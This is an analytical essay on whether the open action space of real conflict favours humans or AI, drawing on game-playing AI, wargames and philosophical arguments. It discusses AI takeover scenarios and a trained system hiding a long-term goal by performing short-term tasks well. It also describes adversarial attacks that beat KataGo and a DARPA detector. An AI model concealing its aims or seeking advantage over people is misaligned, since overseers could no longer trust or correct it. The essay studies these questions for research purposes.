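# Whether the open action space of real conflict favors humans or a more inventive AI

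## Closed games and open conflict

Computers now play most of the well-known strategy games better than any person. The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the subject, lists backgammon, checkers, Go, poker and StarCraft among the other games in which machines have reached the highest level. In the most famous of these results, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a computer to play Go that well.

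These victories often come up in arguments about what would happen if AI systems and people came into serious conflict. Optimists argue that they are less worrying than they look, because a game has rules, while in a real conflict people can change what the contest is. The usual reply is that a machine more capable than people in general, and not just at one game, would also be better at changing the contest. Both arguments depend on a distinction between games and real conflict that is easy to state loosely.

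### What a closed game fixes

In a closed game, the players, legal moves, boundaries and winning condition are fixed in advance and enforced. In chess, the standard example, two players take turns, each kind of piece moves in its own way, nothing outside the 64 squares counts, and the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss.

People tend to overlook that a closed game depends on enforcement. In a tournament hall, a human arbiter enforces the Laws of Chess, which the international federation, FIDE, publishes. FIDE concedes in the preface that the Laws "cannot cover all possible situations that may arise during a game", and it leaves the rest to arbiters, whom it assumes to have competence, sound judgement and absolute objectivity. It also warns that a very detailed rule might keep an arbiter from finding the fair solution. So a chess match played in person is closed only as long as the arbiter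 can keep it closed. In a chess program, by contrast, players can only make legal moves because the software accepts nothing else.

An open action space is one in which no complete list of possible actions exists, and only physical law and the actors' means set limits. Even a very large action space can be closed. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points on the board. In the video game StarCraft II, a player has roughly 100 million possible actions at each step, counting every click on the screen, according to *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020). Those actions still form a complete list, and the game's code determines what each one does. The list does not include actions outside the game, such as buying the company that runs the server.

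### How the game-playing programs learned

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest example of the method. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the game's result (v). Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried much. The search produces better move probabilities (π) than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log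 p, plus a small penalty on large weights, so that the network predicts the result more accurately and its first guess at the move probabilities moves closer to what the search found with 800 simulations. The improved network then plays the next games, and the process repeats. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program at the time, after four hours of training. After nine hours and 44 million games against itself, it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

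The recipe relies on three features of chess. The first is a perfect simulator, because the program's copy of the rules gives exactly the position that would follow from any move, so practice games work just like real ones. The second is the freedom to go back and try again, since a lost game has no lasting consequences and the next one starts from the same position. The third is a clear score, which leaves no doubt about who won. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, make the second feature precise for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns from rewards. They define a simulator as software in which actions have no real consequences, so the researcher can run many copies in parallel, jump back to any earlier state, and sample several outcomes of the same action. They class AlphaZero among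 the methods suited to mastering a simulator, and they exclude such methods from learning in the real world, where the agent gets only one environment and its mistakes have real consequences.

The first feature proved less essential than it had seemed. Goodman and colleagues describe MuZero, a later DeepMind program that had to learn its own model of how each game responds to a move. It searched within that model to choose its moves, and it matched or beat earlier programs at Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. But MuZero learned each model from a game whose rules never changed and which DeepMind could restart as often as it liked. For the board games alone, DeepMind used 1,000 specialised chips to generate practice games.

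### What real conflict leaves open

Hardly any of this carries over to a war, a political struggle or a fight between companies. A general who loses a battle can't replay it with a different plan. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning (2025)* argues more generally that perfect simulators are impractical to build for most real problems, because nobody can summarize the underlying physics concisely enough. Researchers can have a program learn a simulator from data instead. But the learned simulator contains errors, the agent learns habits that fit those errors, and naive training of this kind does not produce the superhuman results seen in games. Conflict seems especially hard to simulate, because opponents may think of actions that nobody put in the simulator.

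David Silver, who helped build AlphaZero, takes a similar view of the record so far. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that agents trained this way did not bridge the gap between simulation and reality, and they describe simulation as closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. They don't think the gap is permanent, and they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability mostly by learning from their own experience.

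The score is as much of a problem as the simulator. Goodman and colleagues compared games on 14 features for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which wanted to know whether the methods behind the Go and StarCraft results would work in military wargames. The aim in chess never changes, but a wargame commander trying to take a strategic location may be ordered mid-game to fall back and reinforce another front. None of the games that AI researchers commonly used as tests included such a change. Wargames also often have several aims at once, such as taking ground while keeping casualties and costs low. A designer can convert these aims into victory points, but if the weights are off, a program will maximize its points by behaving in ways no commander would.

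The players can change as well. A wargame may include a neutral force, or a side that joins one of the two main opponents depending on events, and then negotiation can decide the outcome. The two main sides usually differ in equipment, starting position and goals. This complicates self-play, because a policy that Blue has learned for itself predicts Red's actions poorly.

Even a wargame simplifies conflict, because its organisers have written down who takes part and what each side wants. In an actual war, a government may be unsure what it would settle for, and its ministers may disagree. Allies may join late or make a separate peace. Nobody can list all the possible actions, since some depend on things that nobody has invented yet.

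### A chess match in a real room

Between the sealed game and the open conflict there are intermediate cases, and it helps to have one example that covers all of them. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry in an online reference work with much material on AI alignment, offers a good one: a game of chess between two players who are physically in a room. The entry lists things a player could do there besides playing well, in support of the claim that nearly every real-world problem is a rich domain, roughly one too large and irregular for people to search fully. The items on that list, and a few others, sort into four levels of departure from ordinary play:

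- A surprising legal move. The player sacrifices a queen for reasons the opponent can't see, or picks a move because it is likely to fool this opponent in particular.
- An illegal move on the board. The player switches two pieces while the opponent is looking away.
- An action off the board. The player bribes the referee, drugs the opponent, or sabotages the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.
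- A change in what counts as winning. The player gets whatever the victory was supposed to bring by some other route. Someone who came for the prize money, for instance, might offer before the first move to split it.

The celebrated creativity of game-playing AI consists entirely of surprising legal moves. Plaat reports that commentators described some of AlphaGo's moves against Lee Sedol as beautiful and creative, and that human professionals have since studied its games for ideas. But AlphaGo made each of those moves by placing a stone on an empty point of the board when its turn came. Lee Sedol knew that AlphaGo might play there, and was surprised because he had underrated the move. Discovering that the referee works for the opponent would be a different kind of surprise, because it falls outside the rules of the game.

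Here, "changing the game" means the other three levels: acting outside the moves, boundaries, participants or aims that the opponent took as given. AlphaZero can do none of them because it can only choose from a fixed set of moves. Silver and colleagues encode a chess move as one of 4,672 possibilities, which is 64 squares to pick a piece up from times 73 ways of moving it. Many of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. Bribery is not among the 4,672, and further training could not add it, because training only redistributes probability among them. A system of this sort is game-bound. A general agent, one that can pursue aims across many kinds of task, including tasks it did not train for, does not have this limit. For example, a language model can write a sentence about bribing a referee, and it can write to the referee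 if someone connects it to an email account.

Each level also has its own enforcer, and the enforcers get weaker further from the board. The arbiter watches the pieces. The federation and the police deal with bribes and drugs, but probably only after the game. Nobody polices the split of the prize money unless someone thought to forbid it. Enforcers can only guard against actions that somebody has thought of. The Arbital entry gives an example, perhaps a far-fetched one, that no arbiter would look for, in which a nonhuman player makes a badly designed circuit work as a radio and uses it to reach a nearby wireless network.

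The boundaries between the levels blur. Arbital's list also includes annoying the opponent, which a player could do by humming during the opponent's turn, without touching a piece or bribing anyone. FIDE leaves it to the arbiter to judge questions like whether this is gamesmanship or an offence.

### Rigid and free-play wargames

Armies met the same problem two centuries ago, when they wanted games to train officers for real battles. In 1824 the Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz presented a game called Kriegsspiel to the king and his generals. Players wrote orders, and an umpire moved the blocks on the map, rolled dice for losses and decided anything the rulebook didn't cover. By the 1870s officers were complaining that the rules had grown too rigid to represent what can happen in a battle and kept the umpire from using his expertise. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed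 dropping the rules and letting the umpire decide everything.

Both styles of wargame are still in use. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) calls them quantitative and qualitative, and their older names are rigid and free-play. A rigid wargame offers a fixed set of options on each turn, and the rules determine what each option does. In a free-play wargame, players can propose any action possible in real life, and an umpire decides the result. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, built rival Cold War games. The mathematicians built a rigid game and the social scientists built a free-play one.

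A game can allow free talk without being free-play. In the board game Diplomacy, players may promise, threaten and lie as they please, but they must choose their orders from a short list such as attack and support. Several early experiments that put language models into wargames also limited them to a fixed list, with 7 kinds of move in one and 27 in another. Hogan and Brennen built a free-play system in which language models can play the sides and umpire the game, and later tests of this type bear on how such models behave without a fixed list of moves.

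A free-play wargame is the closest tabletop equivalent to an open action space, but its outcomes depend on what the umpire believes would work. If a player proposes something so new that the umpire can't picture it working, it fails, even if it would have worked in the field. A bad plan may succeed if the player describes it confidently. This probably puts the most inventive players at a disadvantage, though it could also favor those who are merely persuasive. Goodman and colleagues also note that players tend to "play the game" rather than the problem it represents. On the last turn, they may stake everything on a slim chance of victory because the game will end before the enemy can attack again. AI players are especially prone to this when their reward is badly specified.

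### The question

Suppose one of two sides is more inventive, meaning that it more often finds useful actions the other has not thought of. Let S be the set of actions available to them, and p(S) the probability that the more inventive side gets what it wants. Now replace S with a larger set T that contains it, for example by going from the moves of chess to everything a person could do in the room. The dispute comes down to whether p(T) is higher or lower than p(S).

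Whether openness helps people is a separate question from who ends up ahead. The best chess programs already win or draw essentially every game against people, so p(S) has almost no room to rise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it fell from 99% to 80% once everything in the room was allowed. The optimists would be right that openness helps people, but people would still lose four times out of five.

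The answer also depends on who gains options when the action space opens. If the opponent is AlphaZero, only the human gains any, so the change almost certainly favors the human. If it's a general agent, both sides gain options, though perhaps different ones, since a person in the room can reach over and take a piece, which a program on a server can't do. Whether a given AI system is more inventive than people, in the sense of finding more useful actions, has to be tested. Numbers, practical know-how and the ability to move things in the physical world are also advantages, and a fair comparison of inventiveness has to hold them equal before letting them vary.

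Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, observe that people in a real conflict, unlike chess players, can use every tool they have, including AI tools. They consider the relevant contest to be between an AI that plans for the long term and people who have AI systems helping them with shorter tasks. They also argue that the real world is too chaotic to reward very elaborate strategy. If they're right about that, widening the set of actions could lower p even if the human side invents nothing, because the outcome would depend less on skill of any kind and more on luck.

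## The argument that people win by leaving the game

The optimist argument usually turns up as a passing remark, and it is easier to assess with its premises written out:

1. AI systems earned their superhuman record in closed games.
2. They earned it with the help of features that real conflict lacks, such as a perfect simulator, free restarts and a clear score.
3. People in a real conflict can leave the game, and they do.
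4. An AI system cannot follow them when they leave.
5. So the record in games is a poor guide to how AI would fare against people in a real conflict.

The first two premises are fairly uncontroversial as history. Mind Matters' *Why AI Can’t Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games* makes both points, that a program can search the clearly defined states of a board game and that war has few such states outside narrow tactical problems, such as the best pattern for finding a submarine. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI benefits a lot from peace. Companies have plenty of data, many chances to train a system and a legal order to work in, whereas war is rare, confusing and lawless.

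Lindsay also retells a case that shows how a machine can fail because of premise 3. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. One of his objections was that nobody can write fire-control software without assuming something about the enemy's weapons, and the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. The enemy doesn't have to understand the software to defeat it this way. Armed forces normally send people to repair the software, and Parnas mentioned programmers who travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, but he expected a missile war to last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs. People have also fooled newer systems, as when Marines got past a detection camera by hiding under a cardboard box.

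All four premises hold for a game-bound system. The fourth holds by design, since AlphaZero playing chess can only make chess moves, and Parnas's missile shield couldn't have rewritten itself. For a general agent, premises 1 and 2 don't count as evidence against it, because they describe how other systems became good at other tasks. Premise 3 is about people and holds against any opponent. Optimists need a new argument for premise 4, because an agent that can write software might do the job of the programmers in the helicopter.

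The conclusion is also too weak to support a prediction that people would win. If the record in games is a poor guide, AlphaGo's victory is no reason to expect people to win or lose a conflict with AI. Someone could accept all five lines of the argument and still expect the AI to win because of what AI systems have done outside games. An optimist who predicts human victory needs a reason to believe that premise 4 is true of general agents, and scholars have proposed at least three.

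### Abduction

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that war requires abduction, whereas machine learning relies on induction. Induction generalizes from past cases, as when we conclude that ravens are black because every raven so far has been black. Abduction works back from an odd fact to the best explanation for it. Suppose a scout reports that the enemy's campfires are burning brightly but that he can't hear any horses. Going by past cases, the fires mean the enemy is still camped there. A good officer may guess that the enemy has marched off in the dark and left the fires as a decoy, even if she has never come across the trick. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither kind of inference can replace the other, so more data or computing power won't make a machine fit for command. They apply this to tactics as well as strategy.

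How a system learns doesn't settle what it can do afterwards. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, which is about as inductive as training gets. But much of that text consists of people explaining odd facts, and a model that predicts it well has to come up with explanations too. Given the scout's report, a current model would very likely mention the decoy. It might only be repeating a trick from its training text, but officers read about old tricks too, and military academies teach past campaigns partly for that reason. If learning from past cases ruled out abduction, the officer couldn't do it either, because evolution and experience shaped her brain, and both work on past cases.

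The remaining question is how often a machine finds the right explanation in a situation unlike any in its training, compared with a good officer. The officer may well do better, but that needs to be tested, whereas Hunter and Bowen present it as a matter of principle.

Hunter and Bowen's argument also covers less than their title suggests. It is about "narrow" AI, which they identify with machine learning. They write that general AI exists only in science fiction, and they cite Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI* for the view that no known research programme could lead to it. Read that way, their argument supports premise 4 for game-bound systems, where it hardly needs support. Language models don't fit neatly into this division between narrow and general AI, because they are products of machine learning but take on tasks that nobody trained them for.

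Hunter and Bowen argue that the biggest hurdle for military AI is undecidability. A class of questions is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every question in it correctly in a finite time. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is Turing complete, meaning that players could in principle arrange the cards so that the game runs any computer program, so no algorithm can work out the winner from every possible position. But nobody has shown that a person can do it either, and people play Magic all the time. Undecidability only rules out perfect play, and to win, a player just has to play better than the opponent.

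### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, think that abduction isn't enough anyway. Guessing that a dead battery is keeping a car from starting means choosing from known parts and known faults, which a program can do. But they argue that no program can discover a new use for an object. If they're right, premise 4 holds for every AI system that runs on a computer, including general agents. That would matter a great deal in conflict, because changing the game often means putting something to a new use, as when a chess player sabotages a security camera to frame the opponent.

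Their central term is affordance, which means something the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill, given its goals. A step affords climbing, for instance, and a locked door is an obstacle. The argument goes like this:

- Any object has an indefinite number of uses. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts.
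- No use follows from another. Knowing that the block holds down paper doesn't reveal that its corners break shells.
- So nobody can write out a complete list of uses in advance.
- An algorithm (any process that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run) works only with the objects, properties and relations in its starting description of the world, plus whatever follows from them. It can recombine these in vast numbers, like Lego bricks. It can't do what someone with a cutter and sticky tape can do to Lego.
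- So an algorithm can't find a use that wasn't already implicit in its starting description.

They think a body wouldn't help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block it uses as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it can't tell that this fact matters and that "move to the left" doesn't. The steps towards the goal don't look like progress until the last one succeeds, so the robot has no rising score to follow and has to rely on luck.

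The argument's weak point is the move from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". A short program can run through every possible string of words, and it will eventually print "crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block", along with every other use that a person could describe in English. In practice this is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different strings of ten words. But it shows that a system that writes text can express the new use, so it isn't blocked by a missing category as AlphaZero was. The hard part is picking out the useful strings, which takes search and judgement, and both systems and people can do these better or worse.

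Roli and colleagues anticipate something like this in their reply to an objection about deep learning. They answer that people choose the training data and the score, which already fix the system's categories implicitly. They say a program could arrive at the coconut trick if it knew that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovery, because the premises already contained the answer. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block presumably also knows those three things, or learns them by trying.

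If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, an algorithm could do whatever the brain does, including finding new uses for things, so the argument couldn't rule out algorithms without ruling out brains too. Roli and colleagues respond by denying that organisms are Turing machines. They hold that an organism builds and maintains itself, so things matter to it and it can have goals, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. This keeps the argument consistent, but nobody has observed a brain doing something that a Turing machine provably can't, and as far as anyone knows a big enough computer could closely approximate the physics of a brain. They also credit crows and chimpanzees with the ability to find new uses, and bacteria too, in a more limited sense. An ability that bacteria have and every computer lacks isn't much help in predicting how well a computer would do against a human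 general.

Roli and colleagues support their argument by claiming that nothing an AI system does comes from the "historicity of internal organization". In the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter objects that the phrase is an obscure way of saying memory, which language models have in their learned weights and in the text they are working on. This doesn't fully answer the claim, because Roli and colleagues mean an organization that keeps itself going, which a file of weights doesn't do. Still, it isn't clear why keeping itself going should help a system find a use for an engine block.

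They raise a more practical problem themselves and call it "quite serious". Perhaps nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm that mimics agency from the real thing, and then their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their account of agency explains more about living things than its rivals do. That may be a good answer in the philosophy of biology, but someone in a conflict with the algorithm only needs to know what it will do. They also concede that computers can model some, maybe even most, of what an organism does, and that modellers can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. They compare the remaining gap with the incompleteness of arithmetic that Gödel proved, which seldom troubles working mathematicians, and a gap of that kind might never affect a war.

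Jaeger has kept this position as AI has changed. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms can't. In a July podcast episode, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he says the basic difference between the two is the ability to judge which problems are relevant. Judging relevance is hard in an open action space. But an AI in a conflict doesn't need to invent its goal, since a government or a company can supply one. A goal such as "stop that convoy" already makes some facts relevant and others not. How well the system then picks out the right facts is, again, a matter of degree.

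Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar point about Landgrebe and Smith's related argument that nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. He replies that they have shown this to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and that showing it to be logically impossible would need a different proof. The coconut argument probably has the same limitation. It describes something that was hard for the programs of its day, and an optimist who relies on it assumes it will stay hard.

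### Small and large worlds

A more modest defence of premise 4 starts from decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described an ideal decision-maker who lists every state the world might be in, every available act, and the consequence of each act in each state. The decision-maker gives each state s a probability p(s) and picks the act a with the highest expected utility, Σ p(s)·u(a, s), where u measures how good the consequence is. Savage thought this made sense only in what he called a small world, where someone can draw up these lists. In a large world, some states and acts are missing from the lists, so the sum leaves out terms, and nobody knows how much they would have added. An open action space is a large world for everyone, including any AI.

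The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple rules of thumb often beat elaborate calculation in large worlds. The expected squared error of a prediction is bias² + variance + noise. Bias is the error a method makes on average because its assumptions are too crude, and variance is the extra error it makes because it fits chance patterns in its data. A simple rule has more bias but little variance, so it can predict better when data are scarce and variance adds more error than bias. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 investment methods with splitting the money equally, and none was consistently better across seven data sets. They estimated that the standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets.

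War provides even less data than the stock market, so an AI's computing power might not help it much there. But an AI can also use a rule of thumb, such as splitting money equally. Where simple rules work best, the AI loses its advantage without people gaining one. Someone also has to recognize which rule suits the situation, and a more capable agent might be better at that. And a rule that works when there is no opponent can fail against an enemy, who may discover it and set a trap for anyone who follows it.

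This defence doesn't rule out human brains, which often rely on rules of thumb, but it isn't specific to them. Savage thought that people couldn't even play chess by his ideal method, because there are too many possibilities to consider. AlphaZero doesn't use that method either, yet it plays better than any human. So even if nobody can find the best action, some may come closer to it than others.

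### People with tools, and the limits of foresight

Barak and Edelman argue that even if a single AI system performed far better than all humans across many fields, it wouldn't have a decisive advantage. Their argument doesn't need premise 4. It is the best version of the optimist case because it doesn't depend on AI systems staying limited.

The argument has two parts, and the first is about the AI tools people can use. Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, like a bridge design or software that has to pass certain tests. A long-term goal, such as a national strategy for the next generation, requires planning over years and many agents, and nobody can assess the plan with confidence until it has been carried out. They compare the contest between long-term AI and people with short-term AI to a rivalry between two firms, one with a human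 chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the human-led firm to keep up, partly because people may be able to extract useful components from a long-term system, and partly because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

They also expect training to favour short-term systems. If a system is rewarded only after H steps, and each step has a probability d of leading to a dead end, it reaches the reward with probability (1 − d)^H. With a 1% chance of a dead end per step, it would get through 500 steps about 0.7% of the time, and it would learn nothing from nearly all the other attempts.

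The second part is about foresight. Extra skill helps a lot with medium-range predictions, but errors grow with the horizon until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple baseline. Their main example is the weather. Forecasts have improved over the decades, but accuracy still falls sharply with each further day, and heavy computation helps only with forecasts of days to weeks. They say economic forecasting looks similar. If so, an AI chief executive with a twenty-year plan would be guessing about most of that period, as a human would.

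Their other evidence comes from Sweden, where Dal Bó and colleagues compared men's scores on army entrance tests across elite occupations. The average score in the population is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
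| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman point out that leaders, who make the long-range decisions, score lower than doctors and lawyers. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of large firms are only 0.85 standard deviations above it.

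This is weak support. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, the opposite of what we would expect if skill matters less as decisions involve more people. The averages also reflect how people get into each job. Medical schools select for exam results and voters mostly don't, but neither fact shows how much better a cleverer mayor would govern. For companies, Barak and Edelman reply that firms pay chief executives so much that they would hardly overlook an easy improvement, which is a fair but limited point. One of their readers also questions how the jobs are sorted. Mathematicians spent years on Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture before Grigori Perelman completed it, while many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election. Even the doctors average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the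 table provides little evidence about a system far outside the human range.

The forecasting evidence is much better. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, starts at size e and ruins the forecast at size E, the forecast is useful for d·log₂(E/e) days. If errors doubled every two days, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Politics and war don't follow an equation this simple, and Barak and Edelman don't claim they do, but small accidents clearly can have large effects in both. An AI that had to foresee the whole course of a conflict would probably do little better than people.

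Steering a system doesn't require forecasting it far ahead. Nobody can predict where the tip of a broom balanced on someone's palm will be in a minute, but a practised person can keep the broom upright by correcting each lean as it starts. They need to see only a fraction of a second ahead, as long as their corrections come faster than the errors grow. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. Such small adjustments are effective because the system is so sensitive to small changes, which is also why it is hard to forecast.

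The short-range skill that Barak and Edelman grant to AI could add up to a long-range advantage without a long-range plan. If one side wins 55% of small exchanges, each independent of the last, it will get ten ahead before the other side does about 88% of the time. This is a simplified example, since real exchanges are rarely independent. Steering also requires good information and a means of influencing events, and in a conflict the opponent is trying to influence the same events.

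A single short-term success might also be enough. Another reader of the essay objects that an AI only has to find one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 63%. Hacking is a good candidate because it can be quick and the intruder knows at once whether it has worked, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at it. They answer that people with AI tools could make far more use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. That would help against hacking but not against a bribed referee. But failed attempts put people on guard, which lowers the odds of the next one working, and few single successes would settle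 a whole conflict.

Much therefore depends on whether people have short-range AI as good as their opponent's. If they do, they can steer and defend as well as the opponent can, unless they slow everything down by approving each step themselves. Chess is a discouraging precedent. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of people and programs regularly beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. Mind Matters draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history, that new tasks keep appearing in which the team is better for a while. Long-range strategy, which Barak and Edelman want to keep in human hands, may be one of these tasks.

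The tools would also have to serve the people using them. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Barak and Edelman's essay points out that a system that acquired a long-term goal during training would have a reason to do its short-term tasks well, because good performance would keep training from changing the goal. People might then rely on a tool without noticing that it had aims of its own. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that training for short-term goals could produce such a system by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI designed to have long-term goals.

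## Tests in which people beat AI systems by doing the unexpected

It is easy to test on a small scale whether people can beat an AI system by doing something it isn't ready for. Marines have tried this against a camera system, researchers against the strongest public Go program, and journalists against a language model running a snack shop. People won each time, but for different reasons, some of which would matter much less against a general agent.

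### Marines and a cardboard box

The most popular of these stories comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. For its Squad X programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a system that could detect people approaching an infantry squad in a city. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA set a contest that any Marine could win by getting close enough to touch the robot undetected.

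Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines tried to approach and touch a robot without its AI system detecting them. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him.

The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and a somersaulting person or a moving box didn't match. Scharre describes this as distributional shift, in which a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. The system lacked the background knowledge that would make a human sentry suspicious of a box crossing the street, even if the sentry had never seen anyone try this trick.

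The trial is weak evidence. It was a single day's contest, and the story includes no false alarm rate and no comparison with a human sentry or with a detector trained on more varied data. The Marines also knew that the training data showed people walking, because they had supplied it themselves, and an enemy normally wouldn't know this. The system could only detect, so it couldn't send someone to look under the box, and nothing suggests that it could learn from the first Marine before the eighth arrived. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, and the field has advanced a lot since then.

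### A trap on the Go board

Go provides a much better test, because the program was far stronger than any human and neither side could act outside the rules of the game. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict replies when searching ahead. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

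The first weakness the adversary found was trivial. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary learned to get KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way when it played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a new adversary against it, which found a deeper flaw.

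In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attack works roughly like this:

- The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, with some of the adversary's own stones inside.
- The adversary fills in the empty points around the ring. KataGo could still save the ring at this stage, but it misjudges the danger and plays elsewhere. For most of the game it puts its own chance of winning above 99%.
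- The adversary takes the last empty point and removes the whole ring, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move before this happens.

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. With 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary.

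People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against one later version of KataGo. But after some more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version playing with far more search.

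In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence further and added two of their own. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attacks against each defended program.

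| Defended program | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
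| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, the defender needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks are all versions of the ring. They look much alike to a person, and Tseng and colleagues say a novice can easily be taught to defend against them. The defended programs learned to stop each attack they had seen, usually with little downside, but didn't learn the general idea. More search helped against some attacks, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows.

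The vision transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional network didn't cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. A program that plays only opponents with the same blind spot has little chance to discover it.

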